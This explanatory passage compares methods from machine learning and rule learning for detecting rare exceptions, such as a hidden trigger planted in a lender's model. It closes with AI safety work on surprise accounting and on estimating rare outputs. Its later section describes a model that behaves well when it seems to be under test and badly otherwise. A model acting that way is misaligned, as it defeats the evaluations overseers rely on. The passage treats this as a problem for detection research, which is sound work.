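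MaxSynth has no separate pruning step because it minimises the total number of literals and errors, so it leaves out any clause that adds more literals than it removes errors. Suppose the auditor gives it three reversed applications as positive examples and asks for a definition of "reversed". The correct clause has four literals but would remove only three errors, so MaxSynth returns the empty program, which implies that the model never reverses anything.

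Hocquette and colleagues tested MaxSynth in several domains, including drug design, game playing and program synthesis. They compared it with Aleph, an older learner that tolerates noise; Popper, the noise-intolerant system on which MaxSynth builds; and NoisyPopper, an earlier adaptation of Popper to noise. They report that MaxSynth can substantially improve predictive accuracy over other systems and can handle moderate noise, up to 30%. Unlike some earlier systems, it doesn't require the user to supply the noise level.

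These results are good evidence for the score when the deviations are mislabelled examples. A clause that fits one accidental label has no value on new cases, so leaving it out can only help. But Sharma and colleagues point out that MaxSynth gives users no explicit way to state how much noise they expect. An auditor who knows that the lender's model always gives the same answer to the same application expects almost no noise, but she can at best give errors a heavier weight in the score.

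### How badly small disjuncts perform

A set of rules for a class is a disjunction, since a case belongs to the class if any rule applies. Researchers therefore call each rule a disjunct. A disjunct's size is the number of training examples it classifies correctly. Small disjuncts, which correctly classify few examples, are the learned counterparts of the auditor's rare branch.

Holte, Acker and Porter (1989), in *Concept Learning and the Problem of Small Disjuncts*, drew attention to how unreliable these rules are. According to Weiss's survey *Small Disjuncts*, they found the same pattern in two domains. In one of them, a chess endgame, they used the decision-tree learner ID3, and disjuncts covering five or fewer examples accounted for 12% of the examples but 57% of the errors. The error rate of these small disjuncts was nearly ten times that of the larger ones.

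Holte and colleagues tried to fix the problem by eliminating all small disjuncts, but the remaining rules were even more likely to misclassify the cases that the deleted ones had covered. They also tried making small disjuncts as specific as possible, by adding every condition that the covered training examples had in common. These rules covered fewer cases and made far fewer errors on them. But the large disjuncts then had to classify the cases no longer covered, and their error rate rose, so the overall error rate stayed roughly the same.

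Noise explains some of these bad rules. Weiss and Hirsh (1998), in *The Problem with Noise and Small Disjuncts*, trained C4.5, a successor to ID3, on 200 examples at a time from a chess endgame and a breast cancer data set. They changed the class of a randomly chosen share of the examples. In the chess data without added noise, disjuncts of size 40 or less covered 5% of the test cases, accounted for half of all errors and were wrong half the time. With 10% noise, disjuncts of size 100 or less covered three times as many cases as they did without it, because the learner had created new small rules to fit the false labels.

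Weiss and Hirsh found that C4.5's default pruning lowered the error rate at every level of noise they added, with the largest gains between 10% and 20%. A cruder method, which blocks branches covering fewer than 20 examples, did even better at 30% noise. Without added noise, this threshold did not lower the error rate. An auditor who can accurately record a deterministic model's answers is much closer to the noise-free case, where the experiment least supports a coverage threshold.

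Weiss and Hirsh (2000) ran a broader test on 30 data sets in *A Quantitative Study of Small Disjuncts*, using a measure they introduced called error concentration. To compute it, they add disjuncts from smallest to largest and plot the share of all errors covered so far against the share of all correct classifications. If errors were spread evenly, the curve would follow the diagonal. Error concentration is the percentage of the area above the diagonal that lies under the curve. It is 100 when errors are concentrated as heavily as possible in the smallest disjuncts and negative when they fall mainly in the larger ones.

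The Vote data set, which contains 435 congressional voting records, has an error concentration of 84.8. C4.5 learned 50 disjuncts from it, 45 of which had a size below 10. Disjuncts of size 0 to 4 accounted for 73% of the errors but only 5.1% of the correct classifications. A disjunct can have size 0 because C4.5 creates a branch for every possible attribute value, even those that no training example has. According to Weiss, the smallest disjuncts that together cover 20% of the correctly classified test cases contain more than 90% of the errors.

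Error concentration varied widely across the other data sets, from 4.0 to 87.4. It averaged 47.1 without pruning and 33.5 with C4.5's default pruning. On the Vote data set, pruning left only 7 of the 45 smallest disjuncts, and the error rate fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. Across all 30 data sets, the average error rate fell from 18.4% to 17.5%.

Weiss and Hirsh calculated that the average error rate would have fallen to 15.2% if the smallest disjuncts covering 10% of the training examples had been as accurate as the rest. Pruning achieved less than a third of that improvement, and it slightly reduced accuracy overall in the eight data sets with the lowest error concentration.

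Pruning also had a less obvious drawback. Weiss and Hirsh started with the largest disjuncts, added smaller ones until the set covered a given share of the training examples, and measured the average error rate at each stage.

| Share of training examples covered, largest disjuncts first | Error rate without pruning | Error rate with pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7% | 11.6% |
| 30% | 9.7% | 12.5% |
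| 50% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
| 70% | 13.4% | 14.2% |
| 100% | 18.4% | 17.5% |

Pruned trees did better only when the measurement included nearly all the rules. When pruning removes a small disjunct, its cases pass to larger ones, which then make errors they did not make before. Total errors still fall because the larger disjuncts classify those cases somewhat better than the deleted ones did. But pruning is a poor choice for somebody who wants to know which rules she can rely on. An auditor who prunes the loan branch gets a main rule that appears to cover the reversed applications, and the description doesn't show that the rule gets them wrong.

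### Why the group's record does not settle a single case

Holte and colleagues, who exposed the problem, also raised the main objection to a coverage threshold. They argued that learned concepts must be able to include small disjuncts that arise from exceptions and rare cases. Quinlan (1991), in *Improved Estimates for the Accuracy of Small Disjuncts*, accepts their argument. A threshold removes rules that few examples support, including those that describe real but unusual cases.

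Together, small disjuncts also contribute a good deal to accuracy. In Weiss and Hirsh's chess data, disjuncts of size 100 or less covered about 20% of all test cases, too many to drop without seriously harming accuracy. In 1993, Danyluk and Provost found that rules for diagnosing faults in a telephone network were accurate only if they included small disjuncts, even though those disjuncts had a high error rate. Measurement errors in that domain often recurred systematically, which made them hard to tell from true exceptions.

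Pruning doubled the error rate on one of the cleanest of the 30 data sets, a chess endgame with 3,196 positions. The unpruned tree misclassified 0.3% of new positions and the pruned tree 0.6%. The rules of chess determine the outcome of an endgame, so an unusual position is more likely to be a true exception than an error in the data. Weiss and Hirsh acknowledge that a pruning method may be unable to tell rare cases from noisy data.

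Small disjuncts can contain most of the errors and still classify most cases correctly, so their high error rates are less informative about individual rules than they seem. In the Vote data, the overall error rate and the shares reported for disjuncts of size 0 to 4 imply that these rules were right about half the time. The smallest disjuncts that together contain over 90% of the errors were right in roughly three cases out of four.

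An average over many rules also mixes different kinds of failure. Some small disjuncts fit an accidental label, some have a condition that is slightly too broad, and others describe a rare case exactly. In Vote, disjuncts of size 0 and 1 made three-quarters of the errors among those smaller than 10, so averaging them with rules that have several supporting examples makes those rules look worse than they are. The auditor's 14 candidates are an extreme example. If one of them is the trigger, 93% of the group is false, yet deleting the whole group guarantees that she misses it. The 93% is a good reason not to trust a candidate picked at random, but it doesn't help her identify the correct one. She could do that with seven more queries.

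Size is also an incomplete guide to a rule's reliability. Weiss and Hirsh found that disjuncts of the same small size made fewer errors when they came from a larger training set. A rule supported by three examples out of 10,000 may therefore be more reliable than one supported by three out of 100. Quinlan showed that, in six learning tasks, small disjuncts that predicted the less common class were less accurate than equally small ones that predicted the more common class.

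Quinlan proposed estimating a small disjunct's error rate using its "context", the training examples that fail at most one of its conditions. If most of these examples belong to another class, the estimate rises. For small disjuncts that predicted the rarer class, this method brought the estimates closer to the true error rates in all six tasks. In the most unbalanced task, the average gap fell from 42.2 to 21.1 percentage points.

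This improvement would count against the loan trigger. Among 10,000 queries, about 60 applications have exactly two of the three attributes, and the model treats all of them normally. With one hit, about 98% of the branch's context belongs to the class "not reversed", so Quinlan's method would start from an expected error rate of about 98%. Yet if the reversal needs all three attributes, the auditor should expect those 60 normal answers. They help to rule out broader conditions that need only two of the attributes, but Quinlan's method counts them as evidence that the branch is wrong.

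## The case for writing exceptions into the description

The lender's model reverses its answer when the three attributes occur together, so a description that omits the reversal is wrong, however high its fidelity. On this view, if a branch takes too many bits to state, the problem may be the description language. In ordinary speech, "birds fly, except penguins" is hardly longer than "birds fly". A formal language with a similar way to state exceptions makes them shorter, so an exception can be worth stating even if it applies to fewer cases.

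### Default rules

A default rule holds unless a listed exception applies. In a logic program, it usually looks like this:

X flies if X is a bird and not abnormal.

X is abnormal if X is a penguin.

*Abnormal Predicates* (Khan and Belle, 2025) traces the abnormality predicate to John McCarthy, who proposed it early in the history of knowledge representation. The word "not" here stands for negation as failure: "not abnormal" holds whenever the program cannot prove that X is abnormal, so nobody has to state that each robin is normal. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic, because a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, if we know only that Tweety is a bird, the program implies that Tweety flies, but it no longer implies this once we add that Tweety is a penguin.

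In the loan example, take only the half of the reversal in which the model refuses sound applicants. Two clauses describe it:

Approve if steady income, no unpaid debts and not abnormal.

Abnormal if rents, second phone number and weekend.

That makes eight literals, counting the conclusions. A program without the abnormality predicate has to list the ways a sound applicant can fail to match the trigger: she doesn't rent, she gives no second phone number, or she applies on a weekday. Each possibility needs its own clause that repeats the two conditions of the main rule, so the total is twelve literals.

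Exceptions can also have exceptions. Suppose the lender exempts existing customers from the trigger. The default program then needs three more literals, one for a second "not abnormal" inside the exception and two for a clause that applies it to existing customers. The plain program needs a fourth clause of four literals. With two separate triggers the difference is much larger, because the plain clauses must combine every way of missing one trigger with every way of missing the other.

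| Behaviour | Literals in plain clauses | Literals with abnormality predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule alone | 3 | 3 |
| Refuses sound applicants who meet the trigger | 12 | 8 |
| The same, but exempts existing customers | 16 | 11 |
| Refuses sound applicants who meet either of two three-attribute triggers | 45 | 12 |
| Reverses the answer for all applicants who meet the trigger | 22 | 13 |

The count of 13 for the full reversal assumes that the program also names the main rule's condition, "sound", so that both halves can refer to it. The reversal then adds 10 literals to the main rule, compared with 19 without the name. Hocquette and colleagues' score is the sum of literals and errors, so the reversal lowers the total once there are 11 hits instead of 20. At one hit per 10,000 queries, the auditor can expect to need about 110,000 queries instead of 200,000.

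This saving has a limit. The flip the auditor can write in ordinary code is already a default with an exception, so her 23.3-bit branch already includes the saving. Any encoding that covers every set of three attributes needs at least 17.3 bits per set on average, which takes three hits to offset at an assumed error rate of 0.01. An encoding can use fewer bits for some sets only by guessing in advance which ones are likely.

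### Testing leftover errors by compression

Much of the work on learning default rules comes from inductive logic programming, which studies how to learn logic programs from examples. *Experiments in Non-Monotonic Learning* (Bain, 1991) explored specialising a rule by adding exceptions to it. A rule that is too general covers some negative examples, which are cases that lack the property the learner is trying to define. The usual remedy is to add conditions until the rule no longer covers them, but each new condition may also exclude positive examples. The alternative is to keep the rule, attach "not abnormal" to it and record the wrongly covered cases as abnormal.

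Recording exceptions one by one only produces a list. In 1992, Srinivasan, Muggleton and Bain looked for patterns in the list. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta, 2017) credits them with the idea of swapping the positive and negative examples, so that the cases a rule wrongly covers become the positive examples of a new learning problem. They reasoned that noise has no pattern, whereas true exceptions may have one that the same language can express.

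A learner also needs a way to tell when such a pattern is real, and the same three researchers proposed one based on compression. In *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy*, Muggleton, Srinivasan and Bain (1992) imagine a reference Turing machine that generates the examples from a hypothesis and a set of proofs, with correction codes that switch the truth values of noisy examples. The hypothesis compresses the data if the machine's input tape is shorter than its output tape. In three domains, this criterion picked out more significant clauses than other significance tests did. It also reliably identified noise that the researchers had added, because that noise was incompressible.

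The result supports inferring that noise is incompressible, but the auditor needs to infer that incompressible data is noise. In her sample of 10,000 queries, a single reversed application takes fewer bits to list than to explain with a branch, so a compression test would label it noise. If a second application were reversed by the same trigger, the branch would take fewer bits than listing both, and the test would no longer label them noise.

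When each reversal has a different trigger, listing the cases takes fewer bits than writing a branch for each. Suppose the model has 50 different three-attribute triggers and the sample contains one hit for each. Listing all 50 cases takes about 450 bits, while writing 50 branches takes about 1,165. A compression test would therefore label all 50 as noise, although the model would repeat each reversal whenever its trigger recurred. Compression can confirm that a group of cases shares a pattern, but it cannot show that an isolated case is an accident.

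### Learning the exceptions recursively

In 1995, Dimopoulos and Kakas turned the search for patterns into a recursive procedure that works with any standard rule learner. The learner's rules count as defaults, so they may cover some negative examples. The same learner then looks for rules that describe those negative examples, then for exceptions to these rules, and so on. They proved that the procedure converges asymptotically to the concept it is meant to learn. As with the two-part score, this guarantee concerns the limit, so the auditor can't use it to work out how many queries she needs before a rare exception appears.

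According to Shakerin and colleagues, the programs that Dimopoulos and Kakas learn use classical negation and an order of priority among rules, which makes them awkward to run in standard Prolog, a common logic programming language. Their own algorithm, FOLD (First Order Learner of Default), uses negation as failure instead. It extends FOIL, a rule learner that Quinlan published in 1990, which starts with a rule that covers everything and adds the condition with the highest information gain at each step. If the rule covers p₀ positive and n₀ negative examples before a condition is added, and p₁ and n₁ afterwards, the gain is

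t · (log₂ (p₁/(p₁ + n₁)) − log₂ (p₀/(p₀ + n₀)))

where t is the number of positive examples that the rule covers both before and after.

Shakerin and colleagues illustrate the difference with four animals: two ordinary birds that fly, and a penguin and a cat that don't. FOIL learns that anything flies if it is neither a cat nor a penguin. This rule fits all four animals, but it implies that tables fly. The rule that birds fly unless they are penguins also fits all four and has the same number of literals, so a score based on literals and errors is the same for both rules.

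FOLD finds the better rule because it allows only positive conditions in the default. Adding "bird" excludes the cat, for a gain of 0.83 bits. No positive condition can then exclude the penguin and keep the other birds, so the gain falls to zero. FOLD then swaps the positive and negative examples and calls itself. The penguin is now the only positive example, and FOLD learns that penguins are abnormal. If an exception rule covers too much, FOLD can swap the examples once more and learn an exception to that rule.

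When FOLD finds no pattern, it lists the remaining cases by name and treats them as noise. In another example, a jet flies but the program contains no other information about it, so FOLD adds a clause that covers only the jet. Jets do fly, but FOLD treated this case as noise because the vocabulary had no word for what makes a jet different.

FOLD can also make the opposite mistake and learn an exception from a mislabelled example. It learned the penguin exception from one penguin, and it has no compression test to stop it from treating a single wrong label the same way. Shakerin and colleagues prove that FOLD's programs cover every positive training example and no negative one. FOLD is therefore in the same position as an auditor who allows no errors and has to choose among 14 conditions after a single reversal.

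FOLD-R, the version of FOLD for numerical data, adds exceptions readily. From a table of fourteen days, similar to Quinlan and Rivest's Saturday mornings, it learns to recommend playing tennis on overcast days, and on days of 75 degrees or less unless they are rainy and windy, or sunny with a humidity of at least 95%. The exception for humid, sunny days is based on one day. The two exceptions and the literal that refers to them add eight literals and correct three errors, so a learner that minimised literals plus errors would leave them out.

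Rare exceptions create a further difficulty because FOLD searches for exceptions only when no positive condition offers any gain. Suppose the auditor's sample contains five sound applicants whom the model refused. An unrelated attribute that 4.6% of applicants have will be missing from all five about four times in five. Requiring it in the main rule then excludes the refusals and gives a small positive gain, even though it also excludes most of the approved applicants. With 100 attributes, FOLD would find many such conditions and could build a series of narrow approval rules without searching for what the five refusals have in common. Shakerin and colleagues state that a new condition should not lose many positive examples, but their published algorithm checks only that the gain is above zero.

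Shakerin and colleagues compared FOLD-R with Aleph, an older rule learner, on ten benchmark data sets. FOLD-R was more accurate on six, equally accurate on three and slightly less accurate on one. The largest difference was on a set of 125 credit cases, where Aleph's accuracy was 53% and FOLD-R's was 81%. FOLD-R had learned four rules with abnormality predicates for that set. On two data sets where it learned no exceptions, the two systems were within one percentage point of each other. This suggests that the exceptions helped, but FOLD-R also handles numerical attributes directly and Aleph does not, so some of the gain may have come from that.

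Both systems were perfectly accurate on descriptions of 7,724 mushrooms, so the length of their rules can be compared fairly. Shakerin and colleagues report that other systems need nine rules with two conditions each to identify the poisonous mushrooms. FOLD uses three rules with one condition each and one rule with two. Under the two-condition rule, mushrooms with narrow gills are poisonous unless they are abnormal. Narrow-gilled mushrooms are abnormal if their gills are crowded, unless they have an enlarging stalk. They are also abnormal if they have no odour, with two exceptions.

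That comparison counts only the main rules. Counting conclusions as well as conditions, FOLD's four main rules have 9 literals, compared with 27 for the other systems. The five clauses that define the exceptions bring FOLD's total to 21, so nested exceptions shortened the description by a little over a fifth.

### Giving the exceptions a name

Khan and Belle use ProbFOIL, a version of FOIL that learns rules with probabilities attached, such as "birds fly with probability 0.96". They then aim to turn this into a rule with no uncertainty by grouping all the birds that don't fly under one abnormality predicate.

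ProbFOIL normally applies a significance test that penalises long rules. Khan and Belle switch it off because their method needs a rule that names every kind of exception. On their test data, ProbFOIL learns that something flies if it is a bird and not a penguin, an ostrich or a dodo. Their program then collects the individual penguins, ostriches and dodos, records each as an abnormal bird and runs ProbFOIL again. The new rule is that something flies if it is a bird and not an abnormal bird.

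This reduces the rule from five literals to three, but the abnormal birds still need a definition. Defining them with three clauses, one per species, would add six literals and make the program longer than before. The implementation instead records facts about individual birds, and that list grows with the data.

Naming the exceptions can shorten a program if several rules use the name. In another of Khan and Belle's tests, with four flightless species and invented facts about where birds live, the abnormality predicate shortened the rule for English birds from six literals to three. Defining the predicate for four species takes eight literals, so it would shorten the whole program once three such rules used it. A model with a single hidden reversal gives few chances to reuse a name this way.

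The tests were also much easier than the auditor's task. Khan and Belle made their data by hand and assumed that it was complete and correct. In the sets they used to measure speed, one bird in nine was flightless, whereas the loan trigger occurs once in 10,000 queries. They point out that even clean data can be ambiguous. If every bird in the data is alive, the data can't be used to determine whether penguins are abnormal birds or abnormal living things. They suggest creating both predicates or skipping the rule, and leave the question open.

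After a single reversal, the auditor can still borrow from this method by adding "not abnormal" to her main rule and listing the reversed application as the only known abnormal case. The addition predicts nothing about new applications, but it shows readers that the rule has an exception, which pruning would have hidden.

### Storing rare cases as examples

Some researchers avoid having to state a condition by storing the cases themselves. In lazy learning, the learner stores its training examples and classifies a new case by finding the most similar stored ones. Van den Bosch, Weijters and colleagues (1997) argue in *When small disjuncts abound, try lazy learning* that this suits language, where exceptions tend to come in families. For instance, the "l" is silent in "could", "would" and "should". A learner that has stored one member of a family has a good chance of recognising another.

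They tested the idea on English pronunciation, predicting the sound and stress of a letter from the letters around it, using 675,745 cases from 77,565 words. IB1, which stores every case and gives all letter positions equal weight, made errors on 7.55% of new cases. IB1-IG, which gives more weight to the positions that carry more information about the sound, made errors on 6.82%. A decision-tree learner made errors on 7.41%, and a neural network on 12.14%.

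Lazy learning therefore had the lowest error rate only when it combined storage with a suitable measure of similarity, and storage alone didn't beat the decision tree. To see why, van den Bosch and colleagues ranked the nearest neighbours of each case and counted how many shared its class before the first that didn't. The average was 15.0 with equal weights and 25.6 with weights based on information. When they shuffled the letters of each word along with the corresponding sounds, the averages fell to 0.50 and 3.41. When they replaced the letters with random ones, both fell to 0.11.

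The pronunciation data contained tens of thousands of small clusters of about three to a hundred cases each. Small disjuncts were especially prone to error in Weiss and Hirsh's data sets, but in the pronunciation data, cases in a small cluster could help classify one another because similar spellings often had the same pronunciation.

Later work extended the argument. In *Do Not Forget*, van den Bosch and Daelemans (1998) concluded that the abstraction in decision trees and neural networks makes them less accurate on new language data, which contradicts the common assumption that a learner can safely discard rare exceptions. In *Forgetting Exceptions Is Harmful in Language Learning*, Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel (1999) examined four tasks: converting letters to sounds, tagging parts of speech, deciding which word a prepositional phrase belongs to and finding simple noun phrases. They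 found that keeping exceptional training examples can improve accuracy on new cases, contrary to what they call received wisdom.

Their results are good evidence against deleting rare cases when similar inputs tend to get similar answers. With a hidden trigger, though, very similar inputs can get opposite answers. Suppose the auditor stores all her applications, each labelled "normal" or "reversed". Only one is reversed, and it has seven of the 100 rare attributes. A new application that meets the trigger also has seven, but it shares only the three trigger attributes with the reversed one, so the two differ in eight attributes. About 90 of the 10,000 stored applications have none of the 100 attributes, and each of these differs from the new one in only seven. Plain nearest-neighbour matching would therefore predict a normal answer.

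Weighting the attributes by information wouldn't help after one reversal, because all seven attributes of the stored case would get the same high weight, and the new application lacks four of them. The sample also contains about 60 normal applications with exactly two of the trigger attributes. Most of these differ from the new application in only one heavily weighted attribute, so they would be closer to it than the stored case is, and the prediction would again be wrong.

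In description-length terms, a stored reversal is an entry in the list of exceptions. It corrects one answer but does not specify when the model will reverse another. It is mainly useful to the auditor as a starting point for the seven further queries that identify the trigger. She can then replace the stored case with a branch.

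## The case for weighing a branch by its consequences

Pruning and default rules count every wrong prediction equally, but some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose somebody planted the loan trigger so that fraudsters could get loans. Those who know about it will use it on purpose, so it will appear much more often in practice than in the auditor's queries, and the lender may lose the whole loan each time. When most of the harm comes from rare cases like these, the lender can learn little about its risk from a description's average fit.

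Suppose one description of the model includes the reversal but mispredicts 1% of ordinary answers, while another predicts every ordinary answer correctly but omits the reversal, so it errs on 1 query in 10,000. The second has higher fidelity, 99.99% against 99%. But if missing a reversal does w times as much harm as an ordinary error, the expected harm per query is 0.01 for the first description and 0.0001w for the second, so the first is better when w is above 100.

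### The weighted rule

The auditor can build this into the description length by multiplying the bits for each answer by a weight:

L(H) + Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ(H)

Here ℓᵢ(H) is the number of bits needed to encode answer i given the description H, and wᵢ is the weight of that answer. Give every hit the weight w and every other answer the weight 1. A correct branch still adds B bits, but each of its h hits now saves w · s bits instead of s, so the branch stays when

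w · h · s > B

A weight of w lowers the break-even count from B/s to B/(w · s). At an assumed error rate of 0.01, the loan branch needs four hits when w is 1 and two when w is 2. A single hit is enough once w exceeds about 3.5 for the loan branch, or about 12 for the 12-character trigger string.

The auditor doesn't know what the trigger is, so she has to attach the weight to something in her records, such as any departure from the main rule or any approval of an applicant without a steady income.

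If w is a whole number, weighting is the same as scoring a sample in which each hit appears w times. (This is exact when the auditor assumes an error rate in advance. With a list of exceptions, the extra copies also change the number of bits needed to state each position.) The share of hits in this reweighted sample is, on average,

wq / (1 − q + wq)

so a weight of 100 raises the trigger's frequency from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The weight can therefore stand for either greater harm or greater frequency. An auditor who expects fraudsters to use the trigger a hundred times as often as her queries do has a good reason to choose 100, even if each reversal does no more harm than an ordinary error.

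### What weighting cannot do

Copying a reversed application adds no information about what caused the reversal. With one reversed application, 14 conditions still fit equally well, whether it counts once or a hundred times. Weighting makes the auditor add a branch sooner, but it doesn't help her choose the right condition for it.

Weighting a branch by its consequences also breaks the link between description length and probability. With one hit, no weighting and an assumed error rate of 0.01, the description with a given three-attribute branch is 16.7 bits longer than the main rule alone, so the odds against that branch are about 100,000 to 1. A weight of just over 3.5 is enough to select the branch despite those odds, because the weight multiplies the logarithm of a probability.

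The auditor could keep the unweighted odds and consider the harm only when she decides what to do. At odds of 100,000 to 1 against a particular branch, reporting it as fact makes sense only if a missed trigger is at least 100,000 times as bad as a false report. But seven more queries take almost no effort, so even a small chance of serious harm justifies making them. This is not enough to rule out weighting altogether, but it favours using the harm to choose the next query before using it to choose the description.

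A large weight also preserves noise. Suppose the auditor sends 100,000 applications and a clerk records one answer in 10,000 wrongly. She can expect about ten true hits and ten mistaken records. Without weighting, at an assumed error rate of 0.01, the 23.3-bit branch saves 66 bits across the ten hits, so it is easily worth adding. A branch for one mistaken record would save only 6.6 bits, so none of the mistakes gets one. If she gives every departure from the main rule a weight of 10, a branch for one mistaken record saves 66 bits. A branch that names four attributes of that application takes about 29 bits and matches hardly any others. Most of the ten mistakes would get such a branch, and the description would consist largely of clerical errors. These branches would rarely give a wrong prediction, but a reader couldn't tell which one described the real trigger.

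Finally, weighting cannot help with a case that the auditor has never observed, because w · h · s is zero when h is zero, however large w is. If w is large enough that one hit is enough, she still needs about 23,000 queries for a 90% chance of getting it. Without weighting, she needs four hits, which take about 67,000 queries for the same chance. Weighting therefore cuts the number of queries by a factor of at most about three in this example.

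### Penalties on individual examples

Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, give a concrete form of the weighted rule. Their system, ILASP3, learns answer set programs, a kind of logic program that can include default rules. Each example carries a penalty, which is either a positive whole number or infinity. The score of a hypothesis H is

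|H| + the sum of the penalties of the examples that H fails to cover,

where |H| is the length of the hypothesis. ILASP3 always returns a hypothesis with the lowest possible score.

MaxSynth rejected the correct clause for the reversal because it added four literals but removed only three errors. If each of the three reversed applications has a penalty of 2 and each literal adds 1, the empty program scores 6 and the correct clause scores 4, so the clause is preferred. It would also be preferred if there were only one reversed application, with a penalty of 5. Hocquette and colleagues weight whole types of error, whereas these penalties can differ between examples.

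An example that appears twice incurs its penalty twice, so here too, copying an example has the same effect as doubling its penalty. Law and colleagues use this to simulate oversampling. When one class has far fewer examples than the other, they may give its examples a higher penalty, because the learner would otherwise probably treat them all as noise.

An infinite penalty forces every acceptable hypothesis to cover the example. This suits an answer that the auditor has checked repeatedly, but it is risky for one she has recorded only once. If she enters the same application with conflicting answers and gives each an infinite penalty, no hypothesis can cover both, so the task has no solution.

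In two sets of synthetic tasks, ILASP3's accuracy was well over 90% even with 20% of the examples labelled incorrectly. But most tasks in the paper gave every example the same penalty, so the results are better evidence that the score tolerates noise than that heavier penalties pick out the right rare examples.

### Surprise accounting

Weights and penalties work only on observed cases. A researcher with access to a model's internal workings could look for the mechanism behind a rare behaviour without waiting for it to occur. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI safety, has proposed a way to score explanations of such mechanisms.

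ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) treats formal proofs as unworkable for large neural networks, because a proof must allow for every way a network's parts might interact, including ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. ARC proposes using heuristic explanations instead. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess, on the assumption that there is no structure except what somebody has pointed out. Mathematicians reason like this when they estimate that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros. They have no proof, but they know of no pattern that would make zeros more or less common, and they would revise the estimate if somebody found one.

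Surprise accounting measures the quality of an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the choices the explanation has to specify, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It has two halves of seven gates each, which receive the same eight yes/no inputs, and a final OR gate that combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

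| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates also follow a pattern | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each adds one bit of surprise. Specifying that the last gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 · log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits.

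The third row compares the connections in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each corresponding pair has a NOT gate, while in later layers the two halves match. Stating this for all 15 pairs takes 15 bits. This pattern implies that corresponding signals tend to be opposites, with a correlation of −1 at the first layer that halves at each later one, to −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that the OR gate outputs TRUE rises only from 0.75 to 0.78125. The 15 extra bits save about 15.1 bits, a net gain of less than a tenth of a bit.

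The last step makes that pattern useful. It takes seven more bits to state that wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of "A and B" is "not A or not B", so one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other. One of the two must be TRUE, and no surprise remains. A learner that added one observation at a time and kept only those that gave a clear gain might have dropped the pattern of NOT gates before reaching this step.

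The formula resembles the two-part score, but surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and scores explanations of its behaviour. For the 256 inputs and their outputs, the program with the best MDL score would be one that ignores the input and always prints TRUE. That program predicts every output correctly but doesn't explain why the circuit never outputs FALSE.

The difference matters for rare exceptions. Suppose somebody alters a gate so that the circuit outputs FALSE for one input out of 256. An auditor who tries 20 inputs has an 8% chance of finding that input, but one who compares the two halves gate by gate would find that they no longer mirror each other, however rarely the change affects the output.

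In practice, researchers would often begin with a claim supported by sampling, for example that a model behaves badly in fewer than one in a million cases. They would look for the explanation of that claim with the lowest total surprise, then use it to work out how likely the bad behaviour really is. In the original circuit, the 23-bit explanation is probably the best even for the weaker claim that the output is TRUE at least 99% of the time, and it shows that the output is always TRUE.

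Another proposal is to explain rare outputs in two stages. The first finds an explanation for the model's average performance, which should cover its general behaviour. The second adjusts that explanation using an objective focused on the rare inputs of interest, much as fine-tuning adjusts a model.

### Whether the explanation would include the rare mechanism

The main objection to this programme is close to the auditor's original problem. If a search for explanations has limited compute and scores them on typical behaviour, using bits to describe a mechanism that almost never affects that behaviour will barely improve the score. A model might behave well whenever it appears to be under test and badly otherwise. An explanation of its good behaviour could then leave out the bad behaviour, which matters most.

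The search can't explain everything, because some facts have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did. The explanation has to include this as a brute fact, but "the model behaves well in tests" must not be treated the same way, since it may have a dangerous cause. The search could also waste effort on facts that do have a deeper explanation. A model may have learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and a search that rewarded unifying the two facts might end up rediscovering gravity.

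One response is to attach a slow but reliable detector of catastrophic actions to the model, then look for an explanation of why the detector so rarely raises an alarm. This gives rare, harmful behaviour a direct effect on the score, as a large w would. But it assumes that such a detector exists, and critics point out that nobody has worked out how to trace the detector's output back to the relevant parts of the model.

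Defenders of the programme first replied that ordinary training already solves a similar problem. Nobody specifies which facts a network should memorise and which it should derive from general principles, yet training to reduce prediction error produces a workable balance. A suitable score for explanations might do the same. The critics answer that training only has to capture what improves performance, but an explanation must also capture a harmful mechanism that does not affect performance.

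In a more recent reply, the explanation would cover all the structure that the network learned, instead of dividing a small budget among competing facts. It might be about as large as the network itself, or around a trillion parameters for a trillion-parameter model. Details without structure would need no explanation, because a separate estimation procedure would handle them with more computing time. A very specific question that takes n bits to state might need about n bits of extra advice.

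This reply answers the objection more directly. A hidden mechanism takes up part of the network whether or not it operates, so a complete account of the network's structure would have to include it. Defenders add that "the model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts would rule out assuming it. But researchers would still have to decide which facts about the training data to include, and no one has yet demonstrated the approach on a realistic model. It also requires access to the model's internals, ideally throughout training, which the loan auditor doesn't have.

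### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

A more limited goal is to estimate the probability of a harmful output without explaining it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested four ways to do this on small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two or four layers. Each transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Each method estimated how often a chosen token would get the highest logit when the input tokens were drawn at random from a specified distribution.

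They used eight input distributions and usually 256 target tokens for each, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, too few for random sampling to be useful.

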